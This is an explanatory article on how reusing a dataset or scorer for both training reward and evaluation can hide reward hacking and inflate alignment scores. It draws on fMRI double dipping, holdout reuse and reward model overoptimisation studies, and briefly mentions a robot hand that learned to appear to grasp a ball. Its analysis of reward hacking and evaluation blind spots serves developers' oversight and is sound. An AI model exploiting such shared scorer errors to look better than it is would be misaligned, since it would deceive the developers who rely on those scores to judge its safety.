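# Reusing one dataset for several training roles: how it can hide reward hacking and inflate measured alignment

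## The jobs one dataset can do, and how they become correlated

Developers use data for several jobs when they train and test a language model. Some of it determines the reward, which is the score that training increases. Some supplies the prompts the model practises on, some is used to choose which examples enter training, and some is used to test the model at the end. Developers often use one dataset for two of these jobs, or build an automatic scorer from it and use the scorer twice. They do this mostly to save money, and it often does no harm. But both uses can then share the same error. If the reward data and the final test both favour long answers over correct ones, a model that learns to pad its answers will get a high reward and a high test score, and comparing the two scores won't reveal the problem.

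Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Reusing data can hide reward hacking and inflate measured alignment, which is a model's score on tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The statistical problem is older than chat models. Neuroscientists call a version of it double dipping, which means using the same data both to choose a result and to estimate its strength.

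### From raw text to a graded model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations. Developers then train it on preferences. Many recent recipes follow this with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in which the model writes attempts, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through its stages in this order. Developers evaluate the model during training and again at the end.

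In the preference stage, annotators or another AI model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 to 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as answer 1's lead grows. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so the raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. Reinforcement learning then maximises the learned score minus a penalty for drifting away from the language model's starting point. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs.

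Published recipes rarely give enough detail for an outsider to follow each dataset through these stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) is an exception. It documents eight stages of training on a public pretrained model, starting with fine-tuning on about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. All four jobs appear in the reinforcement learning stage that teaches the model to answer questions by searching the web.

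The questions are the start states, from which the model begins each attempt. The team extracted 36,614 candidates from a public dataset and first removed those the model could answer with its search tools switched off, because they would reward recall rather than research. The model then tried each remaining question eight times, and an AI judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, marked the attempts. The team kept the questions with one to three correct attempts, about 2,200. The same judge determined the reward by comparing each final answer with a reference answer. For evaluation, the team used a stronger, separate judge and public benchmarks such as BrowseComp, whose questions require persistent browsing.

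Qwen3-32B both filtered the questions and rewarded the answers. Suppose the model cannot answer a question, but the judge wrongly accepts one bad attempt in eight. The question then looks hard but solvable, so it survives the filter, and the same judge may reward the same bad answer during training. Using one judge for both jobs can therefore concentrate the practice set on questions where the reward is wrong. The final evaluation used a different judge and a different search engine, so the gain on BrowseComp, from 34.2 to 37.2 per cent, probably owes little to the quirks of the training judge.

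### Why developers reuse data

Human judgment is expensive, so a company that has paid for a set of comparisons has good reason to use them more than once. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes true human preferences as costly, noisy and hard to observe. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that a person has to check carefully whether an answer is helpful or accurate, so a reward model stands in for the person. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human labels.

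Good prompts are also scarcer than the size of public datasets suggests. A prompt that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, is no use for reinforcement learning, since every attempt earns the same reward. Chang and colleagues filtered 10,000 tasks down to about 2,000 for the stage that teaches general tool use. For their last stage, training against a reward model, they considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. One of them, HelpSteer3, had more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score its complex instructions reliably, and scientific reasoning got worse during training. They settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic. The training run used these prompts as start states, ignored the dataset's answers and the human labels it was built to provide, and took its rewards from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

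Fine-tuning and preference tuning can also share a source. The recipe for Olmo 3, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, draws on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, for 302,406 fine-tuning examples and 30,248 preference pairs. Both stages therefore reflect the habits and gaps of one population of users, though they may not use the same prompts.

### Items, scorers and situations

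Two roles can share items, a scorer, or a type of situation. Shared items are the most obvious overlap. Training data is contaminated when it contains evaluation items or close copies of them. Leakage is broader and covers any way that information about the evaluation reaches the training process. Contamination affects safety tests as well as tests of skill. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked three sets of harmful requests against its safety training data. Two had almost no overlap, but 196 of 1,000 prompts from the third, BeaverTails, also appeared in the training data, 185 of them as exact matches. The published results exclude the overlapping BeaverTails prompts.

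Screening can remove much of this. Chang and colleagues searched for eight-word phrases that appeared in both their fine-tuning examples and their benchmarks, added a similarity search for mathematics and science questions, and deleted 4,187 examples. They acknowledge that no such filter rules out all leakage, and that a rewritten problem can get through.

Items can also leak without entering the training data, because developers use scores to choose between versions of a model. Developers usually guard against this by holding two sets out of training. They can use the validation set as often as they like to choose between models or methods, but they use the test set only to report a result. Gal (2024) explains in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* that competitions need a private test set even when entrants never see the validation questions, because entrants can overfit just by learning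 whether their latest entry beat the previous one. Overfitting means fitting the quirks of particular items instead of the task.

A test set can become a validation set without anyone saying so. Chang and colleagues tracked their model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, while training it on programming problems. They carried forward the version from step 33, where the score peaked at 75.9 per cent, and reported that peak as the result of the stage. Using the score to choose the version made LiveCodeBench a validation set. The inflation is probably small, since the score had risen from 67.9 per cent at the first step, far more than a lucky pick between neighbouring versions would explain.

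Testing a model on new prompts does not provide an independent check if the reward model used in training also scores the answers. During the last stage of training, Chang and colleagues monitored progress by having the model answer new prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, and scoring the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that was driving the training. If that reward model overrates some style of answer, it overrates the style on Arena-Hard too. The published results are better evidence because a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers. The win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. Wang and colleagues note, however, that a reward built on an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. Two judges can easily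 share some of these, so a different AI judge is not quite independent.

A test with new items and a new scorer may still present the same type of situation as the training data. IFEval, a test of instruction following, has 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as limits on length or required keywords. Chang and colleagues built training prompts around length limits, templates and keywords, so a good IFEval score partly reflects practice on familiar demands. IFBench adds 58 constraints of other kinds. After the instruction-following stage, the model scored 94.5 per cent on IFEval and 77.8 on IFBench. Familiarity should not be credited with the whole gap, because IFBench is harder for other models too. The 14-point rise on IFBench during that stage is more useful, since it suggests that the skill carried over. For such cases, Gal advises keeping strongly correlated material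 together when splitting the data. A test of safe cooking advice, for example, would use different cuisines in the training and test sets.

Drawing a fresh sample from the same source removes only the overlap in items. The same scorer still grades the new items, which pose the same kinds of problem, so any error in the scorer or in the selection of problem types remains.

### What a shared error does to a score

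The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower claim in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. In the simplest, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. This model is enough to show what happens when the reward and the exam share an error.

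Let A be the true quality of an answer, and let the training signal be R = A + e, where e is the scorer's error. Assume A and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates 100 candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest R.

Since R is the sum of two independent quantities, each with variance 1, its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's R averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. A and e have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given R (E[A | R] = R/2). The winner's true quality therefore averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error in its favour. Selection still helped, because a random candidate's quality averages 0, but selecting with a perfect scorer would have raised the average to 2.51.

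Now somebody has to grade the winner. Grading with R itself gives 3.55, twice the truth. A grader of the same average accuracy but with independent errors gives 1.77. Most real graders lie somewhere between, and a single formula covers them all:

G = A + c·e + √(1 − c²)·u

Here u is fresh noise, again standard normal, and c is the correlation between the grader's error and the training scorer's error. For the winner, A averages 1.77, e averages 1.77 and u averages 0, so the expected grade is 1.77(1 + c).

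| Correlation of errors, c | Training signal R | Grade G | Grade minus true quality | Training signal minus grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 3.55 | 2.22 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 3.55 | 3.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 |

The square root in the formula keeps the variance of the grader's error at 1 for any c, so every grader in the table is equally accurate on a random sample of answers, with a correlation of about 0.71 with true quality. A developer who validates a grader against careful human ratings of ordinary answers therefore learns nothing about c. The graders differ in accuracy only on answers already selected with R.

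Reuse inflates the grade and weakens or removes a warning sign of reward hacking. At c = 0.5, the grade overstates the winner's quality by half. With an independent grader, the developer sees 3.55 in training and 1.77 in evaluation, and the drop shows how much of the apparent gain is error. Reward hacking is growth in the error part of R, so a developer would notice it through this drop. The drop shrinks to 0.89 at c = 0.5 and disappears at c = 1. A developer who trusted the model could still correct the inflation at c = 1 by halving the 3.55, but couldn't recover the warning, because a grade identical to R contains no information beyond R.

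### Where the example is too mild

In this model, more selection always raises true quality, though only half as fast as the score suggests. In practice, true quality can eventually fall. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of optimisation, is how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For the best of n samples it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 100 gives about 3.6 nats, the natural unit of information. In work on tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Matching that by selection alone would take about 60,000 candidates. In the toy model, the best of 60,000 has an R of about 6.0 and a true quality of about 3.0, well above the best of 100. Stronger selection alone does not cause a decline in this model, so the errors of real scorers must behave differently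 from e.

One difference is how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and error under various distributions. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates fades extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the goal, that correlation can turn negative, and selecting harder then does harm. For such errors, they suggest that even a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 to the goal is unsafe for selecting less than the top 14 per cent.

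The search itself also differs. Choosing among existing candidates can only turn up errors that already occur among them. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and each update shifts it towards whatever the scorer has just overrated, so a trick that starts out rare can become common. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes typical outputs as fairly safe from this kind of failure, while "optimizing too hard" leads out of the typical range, where the link between measure and goal may no longer hold. For a reward model, Zhao treats the problem as a shift in distribution, because the model learned from one population of answers and now has to score another. The penalty for drifting from the starting point exists partly to limit this. Experiments on reward model overoptimisation may understate the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that its models were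 too weak to manipulate a scorer strategically.

A shared grader is most misleading under this kind of search. Suppose that further training lowers true quality by 1 and raises the scorer's error by 3. The training signal rises by 2. An independent grader's score falls by 1 on average, but the score from a grader with c = 0.5 rises by 0.5. A developer using the second grader would see both the training signal and the evaluation score improve while the model gets worse.

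## Selecting and testing on the same data in brain imaging and image recognition

In 2009, two groups of researchers reported that many published brain-imaging results came from analyses that used the same data twice. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A single scan covers tens or hundreds of thousands of voxels, so researchers usually select those that respond to what they are studying and analyse only those. Using the same scans for both steps is called double dipping. The equivalent in model training is using one dataset as both the filter and the final test.

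Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), read every fMRI paper that five leading journals published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42 per cent) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. A paper's main claim might not depend on its circular analysis, so they did not conclude that all 57 were wrong.

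Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, looked at a narrower group of studies, which correlated people's brain activity with traits such as anxiety or empathy. Some of the published correlations were above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect relationship, and this seemed too high. Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation researchers can expect to see. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for a questionnaire and 0.7 for a voxel, even a perfect underlying relationship should yield only about √(0.8 × 0.7), which they put at 0.74. They asked the research teams behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of these cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels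 from the same data.

### Ten thousand voxels of noise

Suppose a researcher scans 20 people, measures one personality trait, and correlates it with activity in each of 10,000 voxels, none of which is actually related to the trait. The researcher keeps the voxels whose positive correlation is significant at p = 0.001, one-tailed. About one in 1,000 unrelated voxels passes this threshold by chance, so the researcher keeps about ten.

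For n people, a correlation r corresponds to the test statistic t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²). With 20 people the cut-off is t = 3.61, which corresponds to r = 0.65. Each of the ten voxels therefore has a correlation of at least 0.65, and the average is about 0.69. The inflation is greater if the researcher averages activity across the ten voxels before correlating it with the trait. The researcher chose these voxels because their activity happened to resemble the trait, and averaging keeps that chance resemblance while cancelling much of the noise that differs between voxels. If the noise is independent across voxels, the combined correlation is about 0.95.

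If the researcher now scans 20 new people and looks at the same ten voxels, the correlations average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 for any one voxel. Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, with ten people in each, and also got very high correlations. The scatter plots looked convincing, with no outliers. Researchers often publish such plots to show that a few unusual people aren't driving a result, but a plot of selected voxels can pass that check even when there is no real correlation.

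This mistake predates brain scanners. In 1950 the psychologist Edward Cureton chose test questions that seemed to predict a random outcome, then measured the test's validity on the same data. The validity came out high, and Cureton dismissed as "baloney" all validity figures obtained this way.

### Splitting the data, and what it costs

The remedy is to use one part of the data to choose the voxels and another to measure the correlation. In the example, the researcher could choose the voxels using data from the first ten people and measure the correlation in the other ten. A chance correlation in the first ten doesn't predict one in the others, so the measured correlation averages zero however the researcher chose the voxels.

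Splitting the data lowers the chance of finding real effects. With all 20 people, a voxel whose true correlation with the trait is 0.5 passes the p = 0.001 threshold about one time in five. With ten people, the cut-off rises to a correlation of 0.85, and the voxel passes about one time in 25. Loosening the threshold to p = 0.01 restores the chance to about one in five, but also lets in around 100 noise voxels instead of ten. The noise voxels no longer inflate the result, though they dilute the average across the selected voxels. Measuring on only half the people also makes a real effect harder to detect. A single test at the 5 per cent level would detect a correlation of 0.5 about three quarters of the time with 20 people and less than half the time with ten.

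Vul and colleagues preferred to split each person's scans instead of splitting the people. All 20 people then contribute to both halves, but each estimate of brain activity becomes noisier by a factor of √2. They argued that this loss of power is tolerable because the second half needs only one test, with no correction for thousands of comparisons. However, this split corrects only for noise in the scans. If brain activity happens to correlate with the trait among these 20 people, the correlation will appear in both halves and disappear only when new people are tested. Vul and colleagues later acknowledged that their simulations had ignored this problem and that splitting the people might be necessary.

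Cross-validation recovers some of the lost data by repeating the split so that each portion takes a turn as the test data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that researchers must then select the voxels afresh for every split. They showed what happens otherwise using scans of people who judged whether pictured objects were animate in one task and pleasant in another. The team selected voxels using all the scans, and only then divided the scans into training and test sets. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the task more than 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, but the same steps gave equally high accuracy on random numbers.

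When the team selected voxels without the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant. The original finding for the task was therefore spurious, and the one for object type was real but exaggerated, although accuracy had been above 90 per cent for both.

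### The critics' reply

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the field. They accepted that correlations chosen after many tests come out too high, but denied that the studies had relied on an invalid procedure. They argued that a whole-brain analysis involves a single inference, about which regions reliably correlate with the trait, and that the published correlation merely describes what the search found. They estimated the average inflation at about 0.12, which they called modest. In an interview with the journalist Jonah Lehrer, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, Lieberman compared the search to finding the colleges where psychology students get better grades than sociology students. Describing the grades at those colleges is legitimate, as long as nobody presents them as the average for all colleges.

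In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations…”* (2009), Vul and colleagues did not object to a whole-brain search that properly corrects for the number of voxels, if the conclusion is only that a correlation exists. But researchers had also drawn conclusions from the size of the correlations. For example, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute wrote in 2005 that activity in one brain region explained 74 per cent of the variation in a behavioural measure, while a questionnaire explained 16 per cent. The comparison was biased in favour of the brain measure because only its figure came from selected voxels.

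Lieberman and colleagues also pointed out that the simulation on pure noise used ten people, whereas the surveyed studies averaged 18, and at that size noise seldom produces a correlation of 0.8. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies reporting correlations that high averaged only 12 people. They also rejected the estimate of 0.12, which was the difference between the average correlations in studies that had double dipped and studies that had not. Inflation depends on each study's noise, threshold and true effect, so a difference between averages cannot correct any particular result. They knew of only one direct reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 on independent data, reducing the share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) from 66 to 31 per cent.

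Later evidence favours Vul and colleagues on the size of the effects. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* (2025) cites a study of personality and resting brain activity in 884 people, in which the largest correlation was 0.27. That study used a different kind of scan from most of the disputed ones, so it cannot refute any one of them. Lieberman and colleagues were still right that a careful search can establish that an effect exists, but the same search can badly overstate the effect's size, so readers need other data to estimate it.

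A similar error occurs when developers check an automatic score for language models. They often validate an easily computed score by showing that it agrees with an easily computed label, but the two may agree only because both are based on the same words. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, tested this on answers to factual questions. Both their score and the label standing in for correctness were based on only the first 50 characters of each answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score agreed with actual correctness no better than chance, but its agreement with the label was 0.184 higher. When both used at least 120 characters, the gap was 0.045 or less. A developer who had checked only agreement with the label would have found the 50-character version the most convincing.

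### Consulting one test set many times

Developers usually reuse test sets in a milder way, by repeatedly checking the score between versions of a model. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because each new version depends on the earlier scores.

An extreme example shows how overfitting builds up. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions whose answers are coin flips, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50 per cent. A developer submits 100 sets of random guesses and sees the score of each. Keeping the best set gives about 54 per cent. The developer can do better by reversing all the answers in every set that scored below half, then letting the 100 sets vote on each question. Every set now has a slight advantage on these questions, and the vote combines them. The expected score is about Φ(0.8√(k/n)) for k submissions and n questions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.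 This gives about 60 per cent after 100 submissions and 71 per cent after 500, but the expected score on new questions is still 50 per cent.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to keep consulting one holdout set, meaning data kept out of training, without this happening. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, controls all access to the holdout:

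1. The analyst can do anything with the training data but cannot look at the holdout.
2. The analyst asks about some average, such as a model's accuracy.
3. The algorithm works out the average on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.
4. If the two averages are close, the analyst learns only that the training figure holds up.
5. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted. The algorithm returns a corrected figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
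6. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, so replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and cannot tune a model to their quirks. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size.

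The protection weakens as answers accumulate, because each answer reveals a little more about the holdout. Dwork and colleagues also illustrate this with a counting argument. Let β be the probability that the holdout gives a misleading score for a model chosen in advance. If the analyst has received k bits of answers, there are up to 2ᵏ possible histories, each of which could have led to a different next model. The chance of a misleading score for the model actually chosen is then at most 2ᵏβ.

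If a holdout has 10,000 items and a score counts as misleading when it is wrong by more than five percentage points, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts β, the chance that a single score chosen in advance is misleading, at no more than about 4 × 10⁻²². A percentage reported to one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits. After seven such scores, the bound on the chance of a misleading result rises to 0.39, and after eight it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The holdout can support many more checks if each returns only pass or fail and most of them pass. With 1,000 checks and at most five failures, there are so few possible histories that the chance of any misleading result stays below one in a million.

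These are worst-case guarantees, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the test will usually overfit far more slowly. But Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than roughly n² adaptive questions (where n is the size of the dataset) from an adversary who knows the true distribution. Thresholdout also protects only against overfitting to particular items. If the holdout's scorer makes the same mistakes as the training reward, both averages will be too high by a similar amount, and the algorithm will return the inflated figure.

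### When reuse did little harm

For almost a decade, researchers had tuned image recognition models against the same public images in two benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. This adaptive reuse could be expected to have inflated the reported accuracy substantially. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took images from the original sources, limited the ImageNet search to photographs from a similar period, and repeated the original labelling instructions.

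Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Sampling error was only about one point either way, too small to explain the drops. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
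| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts: overfitting to the old test images through repeated use, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling error. The first two can't be separated using one model's results, so they compared models from a decade of research. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Keeping only the easiest new images also brought ImageNet scores back almost exactly to their original level. The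 evidence fits well with their conclusion that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated testing had done little harm.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found similarly stable rankings among models that may have trained on the test questions. They compared how 47 public models did on four benchmarks and on reworded versions of the same questions. A model should do about equally well on both versions unless it has memorised the original questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions that also appeared in a second comparison, with newly written questions.

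The method can detect contamination when some models have more of it than others. Xiao and Cheng also analysed models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Typical training of this kind gave models an advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording, after adjustment for the difficulty of the rewording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two such models fell 10 and 17 places in the rankings when the questions changed. The main comparison did not detect models trained on the reworded questions, but testing with newly written questions did.

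The first half of the paper's title has weaker support than the second. The comparison measures each public model against the others, so it cannot detect inflation they all share. The evidence that contamination raises scores comes from the deliberately contaminated models and from earlier research, which reported inflation of up to 20 points. The public models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are also fairly old, and Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning in newer reasoning models can hide memorisation from tests like theirs.

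### Rankings and safety thresholds

Stable rankings help someone choose between models, but they are much less useful to a developer deciding whether one model is safe enough to release, because that decision compares a score with a fixed standard. Suppose a model must behave safely in 95 per cent of test scenarios to be released, and contamination adds eight points to every model's score. The ranking is still accurate, but a model that behaves safely 90 per cent of the time scores 98 and passes.

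Small changes in accuracy also matter more near the top of the scale, where safety standards usually lie. The best CIFAR-10 model still ranked first on the new images, but its accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent. If those errors had been harmful answers and the limit had been 2 per cent, the model would have passed on the old test and failed on the new one. Even though the new images were probably harder and nobody had overfitted, the developer would have relied on an error rate that did not hold on slightly different material.

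We also have less reason to expect a company's own safety tests to inflate every model's score equally. Public benchmark questions circulate widely, so many developers may train on them by accident and to a similar degree. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model against an internal test gives only that model an advantage. An automated search that tries thousands of candidates against a safety benchmark is more like the coin-flip voting than like ten years of ordinary research on ImageNet.

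In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise social scientists to decide before tuning how good a result must be, and to keep a set of expert-labelled examples strictly out of prompts and training. This advice would also suit a safety threshold. The first step gives a developer a reason to stop tuning once the result is good enough, and the second keeps what the developer learned during tuning from affecting the final score. Neither step controls how difficult the examples are. Recht and colleagues followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, yet models scored more than ten points lower on their new test set. A developer whose model clears a threshold by two or three points on one fresh test set should therefore check it on another, collected separately.

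## One reward model or AI judge used for both training and grading

A reward model used for training makes the same errors when it grades new test questions. Measuring those errors requires a second, more trustworthy score for every answer at every stage of training, and human ratings cost too much for that. In the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by simulating the human raters. Researchers still use their experimental design.

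### The gold model and its proxies

A large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) replaced human annotators. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the team labelled the answer that the gold model scored higher as the better one. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

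As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model's average score is 0. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation raises the gold score, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

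Setting the slope of each curve to zero shows where the gold score peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β), and the score returns to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.3 for best-of-n. Suppose too that the proxy score equals d, since it grew roughly in proportion to d in the experiments.

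| Candidates per prompt | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

A developer who had only the proxy's scores would see steady improvement and choose the last row, giving up about four fifths of the gain available at 43 candidates. The usual checks would not reveal this loss. The proxy would also give high scores on new prompts, and its accuracy on comparisons held out from its training would stay the same, because those comparisons involve answers from the starting model, not the optimised one.

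Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. A developer who stops early still needs to know when the gold score peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show this.

### Errors the gold model shares

In this experiment the gold model is right by definition. A real developer cares about what people want, and the proxy's error on that standard has two parts:

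proxy − human = (proxy − gold) + (gold − human)

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy's scores and the gold model's, so it misses errors that both models share. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy will learn the same preference from the gold model's labels, and true quality could peak well before the gold score does.

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models tend to be correlated. Theirs all had the same GPT-3 architecture, so the gold model and the proxies may have shared errors that didn't come from the labels. Replacing the gold model with people would not remove the second part of the error, because people can also mislabel what they want. For example, in an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

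### More labels and repeated rounds

More preference data makes a proxy harder to exploit only if the data is new. In the 2022 experiments, going over the same comparisons four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how far a developer can optimize a reward with a given amount of data. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), so the smaller of ln M and K sets the limit.

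The proof treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K allows an average gain of at most σ√(2K), however good the information about the answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws beats the average by only about σ√(2 ln 2M). Once the gain reaches that limit, further optimisation cannot increase it, because the data contains no more information about which answers are good.

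They found in experiments that such formulas explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gold score, and they recommend letting K grow in line with ln M. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing among roughly ten times as many candidates. The extra gain would be small, since it grows with the square root of a logarithm. The rule also has the same limitation as the 2022 design, because it still relies on a gold model to determine which answers are good.

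Many developers collect new labels as the language model changes, so that the reward model learns from the kind of answers it now has to score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and optimised the language model against it. They compared training the proxy on labels from the latest round only, on labels pooled from all rounds, and on a sample from all rounds that kept the total number of labels constant.

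All three did much better than a single round. With one round, the gold score fell below its starting value once the divergence passed about 200 nats, while with repeated rounds it stayed positive. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, probably mostly because it used more data. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had four times as many comparisons. Sampling from all rounds at constant size did only slightly better than using the latest round alone.

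Pooling reuses old labels, but it did no harm here because the labels had the same role in every round, which was to set the reward. The team measured the result with gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

Continuing to train the same language model from round to round was riskier. Behaviors it learned by exploiting an early proxy persisted, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable.

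The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The 2022 formula predicts diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Wolf and colleagues also found that, late in each round, the spread of proxy scores diverged from the spread of gold scores in ways that the averages did not show.

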